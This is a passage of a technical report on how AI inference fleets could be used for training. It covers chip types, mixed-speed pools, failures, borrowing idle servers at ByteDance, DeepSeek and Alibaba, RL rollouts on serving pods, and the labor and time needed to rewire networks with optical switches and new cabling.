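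The LPU's software is another obstacle. A compiler plans all calculations and data movement in advance and assigns each group of chips its share of the weights. During inference, only activations travel between groups, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* explains. Training would also have to send gradients back through the groups and rewrite the weights at every step. Even for inference, NVIDIA pairs the LPU racks with Rubin GPUs, which process the prompts and calculate attention, so an operator could train on the GPUs and leave the LPUs idle.

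Chips of this kind are becoming more common. NVIDIA says the LPU racks are in full production. OpenAI (2026) plans to deploy its own inference chip, Jalapeño, at gigawatt scale, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that large-scale deployment should begin in late 2026. If such chips take over much of the serving work, a growing share of the world's inference capacity may be hard to use for training, regardless of the network.

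### Pools with several generations of chips

A fleet built up over several years contains chips of different speeds. How much the slow ones hold back a synchronous run depends on how engineers divide the batch. If a tenth of the chips run at half speed and all get equal shares, the pool runs at half speed. If each chip gets a share in proportion to its speed, they all finish together and the pool runs at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the speed it would reach with no slow chips.

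The table compares these choices with leaving the slow chips out. Speeds are relative to a pool of the same size in which every chip is fast, and they exclude communication time. The second row corresponds to a pool that is half TPU 8t and half TPU 8i, based on the chips' peak FP4 speeds.

| Slow part of the pool | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Slow chips left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth, at half speed | 50% | 95% | 90% |
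| Half, at 80% speed | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Half, at a quarter of full speed | 25% | 63% | 50% |

Work is easiest to divide in proportion to chip speed if each model copy uses one type of chip. The slower copies then process fewer sequences, and the software weights each copy's gradient by the number of tokens it processed, so that every token still counts equally.

Pipelines reduce the benefit of including slower copies. In a ten-stage pipeline, a fast copy takes 29 time steps to process 20 microbatches, because the pipeline has to fill and empty. A copy at half speed can finish only 5 microbatches in that time, not half of the 20. If a tenth of the copies are slow, the pool keeps 92.5% of its full speed, barely above the 90% it would have without them.

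Older chips often have slower network ports too, and giving them a smaller share of the work doesn't shorten the exchange, because the gradients stay the same size. An Ironwood pod has about a quarter of the bandwidth per chip of a TPU 8t pod, so its exchange would take about four times as long at a similar pod size. Mixing chips from different makers adds a software problem. Microsoft runs NVIDIA, AMD and Maia accelerators, and Maia has its own transport protocol and communication library. Engineers would have to build software to connect these systems before the chips could add up their gradients.

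### Storage, host processors and failures

Supplying text to a training run is easy, because a batch of 60 million tokens is only 120 MB at two bytes per token. Storage matters more for checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights and optimizer state from which a run restarts after a failure. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is at least 10 TB, and StorageReview says that checkpoints of frontier models can reach hundreds of terabytes. The storage service that Google offers with TPU 8t can move 10 TB per second. A serving fleet with 100 GB per second of storage bandwidth would need 100 seconds to move a 10 TB checkpoint.

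The host processors, the ordinary CPUs that manage the accelerators, are probably fast enough. They already prepare text and schedule requests for serving, and ServeTheHome reports that Google provides one CPU for every two TPU 8i chips. However, routing data through the hosts could limit network speed. On earlier TPUs, data for other pods first went through the host's memory. With TPU 8t, Google added a direct path between the chip's memory and the network card. If TPU 8i lacks this feature, it may not be able to send gradients at full port speed, even on a good fabric.

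Failures become much more disruptive when machines work as one pool, because a single broken chip can stop the entire run. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator fails once every five years. A pool of 10,000 would have a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a pool of 100,000 about every 26 minutes.

Google aims to keep its TPU 8t clusters doing useful work more than 97% of the time. If failures were the only cause of lost time, a pool of 10,000 could lose 8 minutes to each failure and still meet that target, but a pool of 100,000 could lose only 47 seconds. In that time, the operator would have to find the fault, bring in a spare machine, load the last checkpoint and redo the work done since. Google's training pods can do much of this automatically, using optical switches to replace failed chips with spares. An operator who pooled serving machines would need similar spares and recovery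 software, or would have to accept that the largest pools spend much of their time restarting.

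## What training work can serving pods do as they are wired?

Serving pods that cannot train one large model together can still do a lot of training work. Companies already lend idle serving machines to jobs that fit on a few servers. Reinforcement learning, which now takes a large share of the computing behind some models, consists mostly of inference.

### Lending idle servers at ByteDance

Fewer people use online services in the early morning, so part of a serving fleet is idle then. Researchers from ByteDance and several universities studied how to lend these machines to training jobs, first in *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) and then in a revised version, *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023). ByteDance had separate clusters for training (3,544 GPUs, mainly NVIDIA V100s) and inference (4,160 GPUs, mainly the weaker T4s). The share of inference GPUs in use ranged from 42% before dawn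 to 95% at the evening peak. Training jobs waited about 50 minutes on average to start.

Lyra is a scheduler that moves whole servers between the two clusters.

1. **Lending.** The inference cluster predicts its demand for the next five minutes and offers the servers it won't need. It always keeps 2% of its capacity in reserve.
2. **Filling.** Lyra gives every training job its minimum number of workers, then offers extra workers to elastic jobs, which can grow and shrink while they run. It prefers to put elastic jobs on borrowed servers.
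3. **Reclaiming.** When users return, Lyra first removes the extra workers, which slows their jobs but stops none of them. On average, this met 53.5% of the demand for returned servers.
4. **Interrupting.** If the inference cluster needs more servers back, Lyra stops whole jobs, starting on the servers with the lowest cost. A job on one server adds 1 to that server's cost, and a job spread over two adds a half to each. Lyra would thus reclaim two servers that share one job before two that each run a job of their own.

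Not every job could run on borrowed machines. In ByteDance's records, 21% did not require a particular type of GPU. If the borrowed GPUs had less memory, engineers could keep the global batch the same by using more GPUs and giving each a smaller share. About 5% of jobs suited elastic scaling, but these were large and used 36% of the training cluster's resources. The suitable models included ResNet and BERT, which are tiny by 2026 standards.

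Li, Xu and colleagues simulated 15 days of ByteDance's work, with 50,390 training jobs. Lyra cut the average wait from 3,072 to 2,010 seconds and the average time to complete a job, including the wait, from 4.6 to 3.1 hours. Across both clusters, the share of GPUs in use rose from 52% to 65%. There were about 12 interruptions for every 100 jobs submitted. In a smaller test on 64 real GPUs, an interruption delayed a job by 63 seconds on average. A job that saved no checkpoints would lose all its progress. The 2022 version describes this as common at ByteDance.

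These results come from simulation and a small test, so they don't show how much lending ByteDance did in practice. They also provide little evidence about slow networks, because Lyra lends only within one data center, where bandwidth between servers is consistently high. In the simulation, elastic jobs sped up in proportion to their workers. When the researchers assumed that each extra worker lost 20% of its contribution, average completion time rose by only 6%, but most of the jobs in that test had a fixed size.

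### DeepSeek's nightly reassignment

DeepSeek routinely uses some of its serving nodes (servers) for research and training at night, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). During the day, when demand is high, it uses all nodes to serve users.

Over 24 hours in late February 2025, V3 and R1 ran on 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800 GPUs, so the peak was 2,224 GPUs and the average 1,814. If every server not needed for users went to research and training, they received an average of 410 GPUs, or 9,840 GPU-hours per day, a fifth of what a 2,048-GPU run like V3's uses in a day.

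DeepSeek serves its models on the same type of GPU that it trained V3 on and, according to its overview, in the same number formats. Moving a server between serving and training therefore only requires a change of software. The training jobs that DeepSeek runs on its serving machines at night are good evidence that such machines can train, but weak evidence that the whole fleet could work on one model, because DeepSeek doesn't say how large those jobs are.

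### How much idle capacity breaks locality rules?

In a large fleet, the idle GPUs may be too scattered for a job that needs well-connected GPUs. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Alibaba over six months in 2025, in a shared cluster with 155,410 GPUs of many types. The records exclude pretraining of the largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters.

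In this cluster, each access (leaf) switch connects 32–64 servers, or roughly 256–512 GPUs. The layers above are oversubscribed. All-reduce bandwidth was 27% higher when all the GPUs were on one access switch than when traffic crossed between switches. Users with large jobs therefore often ask for GPUs on the same switch, even if enough GPUs are free elsewhere.

Li, Yang and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU or 256-GPU jobs would fit into the free capacity, with and without this rule. XPU-A is their name for a chip from an undisclosed maker other than NVIDIA.

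| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Total | 141 | 94 | 65 | 35 |

The rule removes a third of the places for 128-GPU jobs, or about 6,000 GPUs, and almost half of the places for 256-GPU jobs, or about 7,700 GPUs.

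Other causes were about as important. About 9,000 idle GPUs, or 28% of the total, couldn't be used for requests for 8 GPUs and 128 cores because their servers were short of CPU cores. For requests with fewer cores, the larger problem was free GPUs left over on partly occupied servers, which affected up to about 6,000 GPUs. These numbers can't be added because they come from different kinds of requests. Sharing of single GPUs, which earlier studies emphasized, had almost no effect.

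A company determined to train could ignore the locality rule. An all-reduce that crosses between switches would lose about a fifth of its bandwidth, much less than the sixteenfold reduction in the low-bandwidth examples used earlier. Most of the idle capacity that the rule excludes is still usable for training, though inconvenient.

Alibaba also lends reserved GPUs through its SpotGPU system. Teams with high-priority work can put that work on standby in return for a rebate, and low-priority jobs then use the GPUs. Standby time reaches 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs use 90% of it on average. When a team wants a GPU back, the low-priority job has up to 60 seconds to stop and takes 13 seconds on average. With low-priority jobs included, the share of GPUs allocated rises from 68% to 93%.

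Very little of this borrowed time goes to training. Only 5.9% of training work in the cluster is low-priority, compared with 98.6% of offline inference, which includes generating data and evaluating models. Training jobs need long, stable allocations, while offline inference can stop and restart with little harm.

### Work that fits inside a pod

Offline inference suits serving pods because they were built for inference. Each copy of a model can write synthetic training text, filter documents or answer test questions without contacting any other copy. A billion generated tokens take up only a few gigabytes. In Alibaba's cluster, offline inference makes up 21.6% of the workload, compared with 19.5% for training.

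A pod can also train a model of its own. At 10^15 operations per second per accelerator, the speed assumed in earlier sections, a rack of 72 performs about 1.9 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. That is enough to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters on almost 4 trillion tokens. A pod of 1,024 accelerators would take about 71 days to train a model like Llama 3 70B.

Developers have many uses for runs of this size, such as comparing data mixtures or learning rates before a large run. A fleet of 150 racks can train 150 variants at once with no traffic between racks. Each variant trains synchronously, but only within its own pod.

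Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a modest amount of further training, is possible even for large models. The example model with 740 billion parameters (37 billion active) and its optimizer state fit in a rack of 72 serving chips. At the assumed speed, the rack would process about 28 billion tokens per day, so many fine-tuning datasets would take less than a day. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would take about a year and a half.

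### Reinforcement learning splits into two jobs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. In each rollout, the model writes an answer or works through a longer task with tools such as a web browser. A program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely.

Producing rollouts is inference, so serving pods can do it while a smaller cluster, the trainer, updates the weights. The serving pods send their rollouts to the trainer, which sends back new weights.

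Rollouts usually take most of the computing, though the share varies widely. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a share of up to 70% when the model can write 16,000 tokens per answer. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured more than 70% of total time on tasks that required several rounds of interaction. But in *AREAL-DTA* (2026), the most efficient arrangement of eight GPUs used only two for rollouts with the standard training method, and five after the researchers made training faster.

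The last result follows from a simple model in *AREAL-DTA*. Let T_roll be the speed at which the whole cluster could generate rollouts if it did nothing else, and T_train the speed at which it could train on them. If N_roll of N GPUs generate rollouts and N_train update the weights, the speed of the whole process is

min(T_train × N_train/N, T_roll × N_roll/N)

Adding serving pods increases only the second term. Once the pods supply rollouts as fast as the trainer can use them, adding more doesn't speed up the run.

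### How much data moves in each direction

In an illustrative case, the trainer updates the same 740-billion-parameter model every ten minutes from 4,096 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, so each update uses 131 million tokens.

| Direction | What moves | Data per update |
|---|---|---|
| Pods to trainer | Tokens and their probabilities, 8 bytes per token | 1 GB |
| Pods to trainer | The same, plus the experts chosen for each token | 62 GB |
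| Trainer to each rack | New weights, 1 byte each | 740 GB |

The second row applies if the trainer reuses the serving machines' expert choices, so that both use the same experts. With 58 expert layers and eight experts per token in each, recording these choices takes 464 bytes per token. Even then, all the pods together send only about 0.8 Gb/s on average.

The new weights are the larger load. A rack of 72 accelerators with 25 Gb/s each could receive them in 3.3 seconds. At 1 Gb/s each, as in the earlier example of a scattered fleet, the rack would need 82 seconds, or 14% of the ten minutes. Its accelerators could keep generating with the old weights for most of that time if they had enough memory for both versions.

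In synchronous training with one rack per copy, the same rack would have to exchange about 3 TB of gradient data per step. Without network delays, it would complete about 500 steps in ten minutes. Producing rollouts therefore moves about 2,000 times less data over the rack's outside links, so a network far too slow for pooled training can be fast enough for RL.

Some other kinds of training data are much larger. A developer may want a small model to learn from a large one's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from its text. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and two bytes per number, those probabilities take up about 300 KB per token of text, or 40 TB for the batch in the example. Pods with low-bandwidth links could send the text, but the trainer would probably have to calculate the probabilities itself.

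### Systems that send weights to distant machines

RL systems began to separate rollouts from training in this way before 2026. *RLBoost* (2025) generates rollouts on spare cloud machines that their owner can take back at any time. It was designed for machines that can reach the trainer only over the front-end network, even if they are in the same data center. Each machine fetches the latest weights independently, so one with a slow connection doesn't hold up the others.

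ByteDance uses a system called TensorHub in production. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's trainers send out new weights every few minutes to every few tens of minutes. A machine that has received the weights can pass them on, so the trainer doesn't have to supply every machine itself. In a test with a trillion-parameter stand-in model made of duplicated layers, 256 rollout GPUs received the weights from 768 training GPUs in an average of 3.1 seconds.

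That test used a fast network within one data center. Ye and colleagues also placed rollouts for a 9-billion-parameter model in a second data center, where each server had a 200 Gb/s link to the first. When each copy of the model fetched the weights separately over this link, GPUs waited 7.8 seconds per update. With TensorHub, the first copy waited 2.5 seconds, and the others fetched the weights from it in 0.45 seconds. TensorHub shortened a complete training step from 68 seconds to 60.

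Two servers sharing the transfer would take about 20 seconds to send a trillion one-byte parameters to the second data center. This estimate comes from port speed, but it suggests the link would still be fast enough for updates every few minutes.

Gao and colleagues tested running rollouts on GPUs that are also answering users, which is the arrangement most relevant to serving fleets. They had up to 48 H800s in a training cluster and 64 in a serving cluster, connected by 200 Gb/s Ethernet. When they replayed recorded traffic on a small serving cluster, its GPUs used an average of only 19% of their computing capacity. Their system, ROSE, keeps both the users' model and the RL model in memory, and generates rollouts only when this won't delay users too much. If user traffic surges, it takes memory back from the rollouts and moves them to other GPUs.

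Using the serving cluster alongside the training cluster raised average training speed by 31% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 46% for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with the training cluster alone, under a standard RL algorithm. The serving cluster still met its response-time targets for 99% of requests. The experiment used replayed traffic rather than a live service.

ROSE also reduces the data sent by transmitting only the changed weights and their positions, which still gives the receiving machines an exact copy of the updated model. More than 95% of the weights did not change between consecutive RL updates. Gao and colleagues attribute this to RL methods that keep each update small, though rounding in 16-bit formats probably contributes too.

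The table shows the time to update the 32-billion-parameter model at two link speeds.

| Link speed | All weights | Changed weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gb/s | 96 s | 21 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 584 s | 89 s |

A 200 Gb/s link could carry the model's 64 GB in under three seconds, so software must account for most of the 96 seconds. Sending the changes took only about four times as long at 1 Gb/s as at 200 Gb/s. Because ROSE sends weights while other work continues, these transfers lengthened training by at most 5%.

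*AuroraRL* (2026) applies the same idea to links of 1–10 Gb/s between separate clouds. It reduced the data per update by a factor of 79 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and came within 9% of the speed of an ideal system in one data center. If updates to a 740-billion-parameter model were also 79 times smaller than its full 16-bit weights, each would be 19 GB. A rack with 1 Gb/s per accelerator could receive that in about two seconds. However, the published tests of this method used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and sparsity may differ in larger ones.

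### Old weights and broken machines

In RL, slow links also make the trainer learn from the behavior of an earlier version of the model, because the serving machines keep generating with old weights while new ones are on their way. A moderate delay seems to do little harm. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that replacing the weights without waiting for answers to finish made the process up to four times as fast without reducing accuracy.

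Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach at a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its RL campaign used about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts. Long tasks often ran through several weight updates, so one rollout could contain text from several versions of the model. The engineers recorded which version produced each token and started new rollouts more slowly when the data became too old.

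The largest source of this age was the difference in speed between rollouts in the same group. Waiting for the trainer after rollouts finished added less. In a system like this, a minute of extra transfer time may not matter much, because the rollouts create longer delays.

RL also tolerates failures better than a synchronous pool does. When a fault took down several racks during the Beam campaign, the RL run lost about 7% of the rollout groups in one batch. Beam's pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed. An operator could lend pods for rollouts without first giving them the spare machines and recovery software that a large synchronous run needs.

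### How many serving pods one trainer can use

During Beam's RL campaign, Reflection AI used 3.9 to 5.4 rollout GPUs for every GPU that updated the weights. If a larger run had the same ratio, a trainer with 10,000 GPUs could keep about 39,000 to 54,000 rollout GPUs busy. The ratio depends on the task and rollout length, so this is only a rough guide.

The trainer needs a good network, but perhaps not a very large one. In the ten-minute example, about 50 accelerators could process each batch at the assumed speed, or 65 if they recalculated activations to save memory. Either group would fit in one rack. Beam's trainer was much larger, with up to 1,920 GPUs in about 30 racks, and real RL training is often less efficient than the example assumes. Still, a TPU 8i pod with 1,024 active chips could be the trainer for a substantial run, with other serving pods supplying the rollouts.

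Beam's rollout machines may have been better connected than many serving pods are. Each GPU had 400 Gb/s of bandwidth to other racks, so the campaign doesn't show that the same system would work over low-bandwidth links. It plausibly would, because the engineers kept the heaviest communication inside racks and passed new weights from one group of serving machines to the next. The tools the model used during its tasks ran even farther apart, in more than 20 clusters across four regions.

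### How much training compute needs the wide fabric?

Developers don't publish a complete breakdown of their computing, but the Beam report allows an estimate for one model. The table multiplies the number of GPUs in each stage by the stage's length. It assumes that all the RL machines ran for the full four weeks, with 1,920 GPUs updating the weights and 8,576 generating rollouts, the largest numbers Reflection AI reports.

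| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6,144 | 21.9 | 135,000 | 31% |
| RL, weight updates | 1,920 | 28 | 54,000 | 13% |
| RL, rollouts | 8,576 | 28 | 240,000 | 56% |

By this estimate, about 44% of the GPU-days went to synchronous training across many racks, and the other 56% went to rollouts, which need fast links only within each copy of the model. The table leaves out early experiments, data generation, evaluation and a middle stage of training. The middle stage also needed a good network fabric, but much of the other omitted work could run in separate pods.

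The split could be very different for other developers. Reflection AI believes this was one of the largest RL runs by any open lab, and a developer that uses more of its compute for pretraining would need the wide fabric for more of its work. If Beam's pretraining had been ten times as large and its RL campaign the same size, rollouts would have made up about 15% of the total.

Serving pods can also help pretraining indirectly by taking over rollouts that would otherwise occupy well-connected machines. Moving all of Beam's rollouts to a serving fleet would have freed 8,576 GPUs on a 400 Gb/s fabric, more than the entire pretraining run used.

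## How long does it take to rewire serving pods into one fabric?

Generating rollouts takes little bandwidth between pods, but a company might have to connect its serving pods before they could train one large model together. Connecting them could take less than an hour or more than a year, depending on what the pods already have in common.

| Starting point | Work | Time with parts on hand | Time when ordering parts |
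|---|---|---|---|
| One fabric, divided by software | New settings and a restart | Minutes to hours | None to order |
| Pods wired to the same optical circuit switches | New light paths and link tests | Hours | None to order |
| Pods with unused network ports | New switches and cables | Weeks | Often a year or more |
| Servers without suitable ports | New network cards as well | One to several months | Often a year or more |
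| Pods in different buildings or at different sites | Long-distance links | Weeks to months if fiber is in the ground | A year or more, longer for new routes |

The times in the first two rows come from operators' published experience. The others combine rough labor estimates with supply conditions in late 2026.

### Machines already on one fabric

In a shared-fabric fleet, the pods have enough bandwidth between them, and only software separates them. DeepSeek moves servers from serving to training at night, so the change must be quick enough to leave most of the night for training. At Alibaba, low-priority jobs take 13 seconds on average to free a GPU.

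Starting one very large job takes longer. After a failure, Reflection AI's pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs typically took about an hour to restart and return to full speed. Machines that have never trained together would probably need extra days of testing for their first run, because a slow port that hardly matters in serving can slow training across the whole pool.

### How an optical circuit switch changes a network

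An optical circuit switch (OCS) connects fibers without reading the data they carry. Light from one fiber hits a tiny movable mirror, which steers it into another fiber. Software can tilt the mirrors to connect different fibers, which changes the network's layout without moving any cables. Each OCS port connects to only one other port until the mirrors move again, whereas an ordinary packet switch reads the address on each packet and can send successive packets to different destinations.

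In *Mission Apollo* (2022), Urata, Liu and colleagues at Google describe the company's use of these switches, which they believe was the first large production deployment in data-center networks. *Lightwave Fabrics* (2023) also covers their use in machine-learning systems. Inside TPU pods, the switches link the groups of a TPU 8i. They can also turn part of a torus into a smaller torus by sending light that would have left that part back to its opposite edge.

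Joining whole pods is closer to what Google does in Jupiter, its general data-center network. *Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) describes a network made of blocks of server racks. Each block has up to 512 external links, spread evenly over all the OCSs, of which there can be up to 256. When Google adds a block, technicians plug its fibers into the OCSs, and software then moves some links from existing pairs of blocks to pairs that include the new one.

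A change of layout takes on the order of an hour. The switches themselves would allow changes as fast as routing updates, which take seconds to minutes, but Google's procedure includes many safety steps:

1. Software works out a new layout that changes as few links as possible, and checks that the remaining links can carry the traffic in the meantime.
2. It moves traffic off the links that will change.
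3. The OCSs make the new connections.
4. The system tests whether each link reaches the right neighbor, receives enough light and transmits without too many errors.
5. Once at least 90% of the links pass, traffic returns and the next stage can begin. Technicians repair the remaining links.

Google used to make these changes by hand at patch panels, boards of sockets that technicians connect with short fibers. Poutievski and colleagues compared patch panels with OCSs using data from ten months of OCS operations.

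| | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup from using OCSs | 9.6× | 3.3× | 2.4× |
| Time spent on planning software, with OCSs | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| Time spent on planning software, with patch panels | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Judging by the medians, planning took about as long with either method, but the rest of the work was roughly fifteen times faster with OCSs. If a typical change takes an hour with OCSs, it would have taken about ten hours with patch panels. The advantage was much smaller for the slowest operations, and the comparison excludes final repairs.

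Better planning can also speed up manual rewiring. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes software that looks for a new layout close to the old one. In an example with 28,056 links, Google's earlier method would have moved all of them in four stages, while the new software moved 6,063 in two. Across 4,500 simulated expansions, it cut the average number of stages from 4 to 1.29.

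Operators rewire a network in stages to keep enough capacity for users, typically at least 70% of what it had before. A company that had paused its service could do all the work in one stage. It would still have to check the cabling and test for errors, but it wouldn't have to move traffic away and back repeatedly.

### What an optical circuit switch cannot add

An OCS can only rearrange existing links. It can't give a server another network port, lay a fiber to a pod that has none, or increase the total bandwidth leaving a pod. Two pods whose fibers end at separate groups of OCSs stay separate until someone moves a fiber or adds one. Even Google fixes the number of OCS racks when it builds a network, based on the largest size it expects the network to reach, and technicians must move fibers by hand when they add switches to those racks.

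For a gradient exchange, rearranging links may be enough. Suppose 100 racks of 72 accelerators already have one 400 Gb/s link per accelerator, and each rack's links run to 72 different OCSs, so that every OCS has one link from every rack. Google sends both directions of a link through one fiber, so each link uses one port. Google's switch has 136 ports, according to Fudzilla, so 100 racks would fit.

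Half of the switches could connect rack 1 to rack 2, rack 3 to rack 4 and so on. The other half could connect rack 2 to rack 3, rack 4 to rack 5 and so on, with rack 100 joined to rack 1. The racks would form a ring with 36 links between neighbors. An all-reduce running around the ring in both directions could use every accelerator's full port speed, without any packet switches between the racks. This is an original example, not a published Google design.

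The ring would suit little besides traffic between neighbors, since data for a distant rack would have to pass through every rack in between. Jupiter spreads its links over all pairs of blocks instead. In the worst case, when each of n blocks sends all its traffic to a different block at the same time, the direct links provide only about 1/n of the bandwidth each block needs. Routes through third blocks can raise this to about half. Poutievski and colleagues found little benefit in changing the layout more often than every few weeks for ordinary traffic, but they expected more frequent changes to help large machine-learning jobs, because their traffic is heavy and predictable.

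Few operators outside Google are likely to have this option today. Mogul and Wilkes (2023) note in *Physical Deployability Matters* that several companies sell optical circuit switches, but Google developed its own because it had trouble keeping a vendor's switches reliable at scale. A pod also needs fibers to the switches before it can benefit from them.

### Adding a layer of switches

Suppose the 100 racks have the same 7,200 ports of 400 Gb/s, but nothing connects one rack to another. Two layers of 128-port switches could connect them at full bandwidth.

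- **Lower layer.** Each switch uses 64 ports for accelerators and 64 for uplinks. Since 7,200 ÷ 64 = 112.5, the company needs 113 switches.
- **Upper layer.** The 7,200 uplinks fill 7,200 ÷ 128 = 56.25 switches, so it needs 57.
- **Links.** There are 7,200 links from accelerators to the lower layer and 7,200 between the layers, or 14,400 in total.
- **Transceivers.** A transceiver converts electrical signals to light and back. With one at each end of every link, the network needs 28,800.

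The 57 upper switches are enough, but each lower switch would have to spread its 64 uplinks unevenly, with two links to some upper switches and one to others. With 64 upper switches, each lower switch could have exactly one link to every upper switch, which would make traffic easier to balance but raise the total from 170 switches to 177. Copper cables could replace some of the optical links if the lower switches were close enough to the accelerators.

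Labor is harder to estimate than equipment. Mogul and Wilkes say an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week to a project. That is 833 hours of work, so they seem to assume about twenty people working 40 hours a week, or five people at work around the clock.

The next table is based on twenty technicians and assumed times per link, which include fetching and routing the cable, plugging in both ends and testing.

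| Assumed time per link | Total labor | 20 technicians | 100 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,200 hours | 1.5 weeks | 2 days |
| 10 minutes | 2,400 hours | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 30 minutes | 7,200 hours | 9 weeks | 9 days |

If each switch takes two hours to mount, which is also an assumption, 170 switches would add 340 hours of labor, or less than half a week for twenty people. The column for 100 technicians is probably too optimistic, because only a few people can work at a rack at once.

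Installing pre-built bundles in place of single cables would help. An earlier Google paper, cited by Mogul and Wilkes, reported that doing so saved almost 40% in cost and avoided weeks of delay. According to Meta's *Physical Network Design at Scale* (2026), a 400 Gb/s link needs two or eight strands of fiber, depending on the transceiver. The example's 14,400 links would therefore need 28,800 or 115,200 strands, or 1,200 or 4,800 cables of 24 strands each. Technicians would still have to split the strands and plug them in at the ends.

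A company in a hurry could build a much smaller network by connecting only 18 of the 72 accelerators in each rack, since the others could reach those 18 over NVLink. The network would need about 44 switches, 3,600 links and 7,200 transceivers. At ten minutes per link, twenty technicians could install the cables in less than a week.

Each rack would have a quarter of the bandwidth, or 100 Gb/s per accelerator. That is enough for the earlier example of a 740-billion-parameter model with 37 billion active parameters, if each copy spans ten racks as a pipeline. With a batch of 60 million tokens, each rack would spend about half a second per step sending activations and gradients to other racks, while the computation would take 1.85 seconds.

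Much larger pools need more cable per accelerator. Two layers of 128-port switches can join at most 8,192 accelerators. A pool of 100,000 needs a third layer, which brings the whole network to about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links at full bandwidth. At ten minutes per link, the work would take 50,000 hours, or three months for 100 technicians. Splitting each port into several slower links, as OpenAI and Microsoft do in their training clusters, would avoid the third layer but require more complicated cabling.

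### Why the real work takes longer

The labor estimate assumes that every switch has a place, every cable has a route and technicians know where both go. All three assumptions may be false in an existing data center.

Copper cable is cheap, but it works only over short distances at high speeds and gets thicker as speeds rise. Mogul and Wilkes report that Amazon's 2.5-meter cables grew from 6.7 mm in diameter at 100 Gb/s to 11 mm at 400 Gb/s, and some of its racks hold 256 of them. Optical fiber is thin and can run for hundreds of meters, but it still has to fit in the cable trays and conduits. Google leaves enough tray space for several generations of cable because removing old cables from a working network is risky. A serving hall whose builders expected few links between pods may have less room.

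The new switches need racks, preferably near the middle of the hall to keep cables short. If accelerators already fill every rack position, the company has to move or remove some of them. Even when there is a suitable space, getting racks into it can be hard. Mogul and Wilkes mention pre-cabled pairs of racks that don't always fit through doors.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the network connecting 30,000 GPUs would draw 4.6 megawatts. Scaled in proportion, that is about 1.1 megawatts for 7,200 GPUs. The true figure is probably lower, because their network needs longer paths than the two-layer example. If the hall has no spare power, the company could turn off a few racks of accelerators to free power for the switches.

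Every connector and patch panel on a fiber's route weakens the signal. Mogul and Wilkes put the loss in one company's optical switches at 0.5 to 1 decibel, and a 1-decibel loss removes about a fifth of the light. A link with too many connections may fail even if each part works.

Technicians depend on plans that may be wrong. For example, a database can list a rack in the wrong position, so that a new rack doesn't fit where the plan puts it. Poutievski and colleagues list wrong connections, loose plugs, dust and worn cables among the reasons links fail their tests. If 2% of the example's 14,400 links failed, technicians would have to find and fix 288. At half an hour each, that would take 144 hours of work, which is manageable, but the pool could not run at full speed until they had fixed most of these links.

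Google's conversions of live networks give some idea of the effort. To remove the upper layer of switches from Jupiter, technicians had to move many fibers at each OCS rack, which Mogul and Wilkes say took multiple hours of labor. If each rack took four hours, a network with 32 racks would need 128 hours, not counting preparation. This was much easier than running new cables across a building because the fibers already ended close together.

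Design can take longer than installation. At Meta, engineers working by hand needed months to place the equipment and plan the fiber for a new data center, and weeks to revise the plan when a requirement changed. New software has reduced both to days. It also gives early warning of problems, such as a row of racks without enough power, that engineers used to discover shortly before the network was due to start. But the software assumes an empty building. Meta plans to add support for sites with existing equipment, which rewiring a serving fleet would require.

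### Adding network cards

Many serving machines need only switches and cables. Chips made only for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia2 and Microsoft's Maia 200, can be harder to connect because they have little or no scale-out bandwidth.

Adding a 400 Gb/s card for each accelerator requires free slots with enough bandwidth to the processor or accelerator, and enough power and cooling inside the server. If 7,200 accelerators sit in servers of eight, technicians must open 900 servers. If each server takes two hours, including shutdown, installation, restart and testing, that adds 1,800 hours. With the cables, at ten minutes each, and the switches, the total is about 4,500 hours, or almost six weeks for twenty technicians.

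This estimate covers only servers with room for the cards. Where servers have no free slots, the company would have to replace them or share a few cards among many accelerators. One replacement can also lead to others. Mogul and Wilkes describe how a new machine may not support an old network card, and a newer card may then require a faster switch port and different cabling.

Installing new cards interrupts service on every machine, unlike installing new switches. A company could limit the disruption by upgrading a few servers at a time, but the project would take longer.

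### Connecting buildings and sites

Joining two large sites can take few links, because each site sends only the sum of its gradients. In the earlier example, two data centers with 10,000 GPUs each would need about 27 Tb/s in each direction to exchange gradients during the backward pass. That is 67 links of 400 Gb/s, compared with 14,400 for joining 100 racks. But both sites would need a good internal fabric, and a fleet scattered over a hundred small sites would need similar bandwidth at every one.

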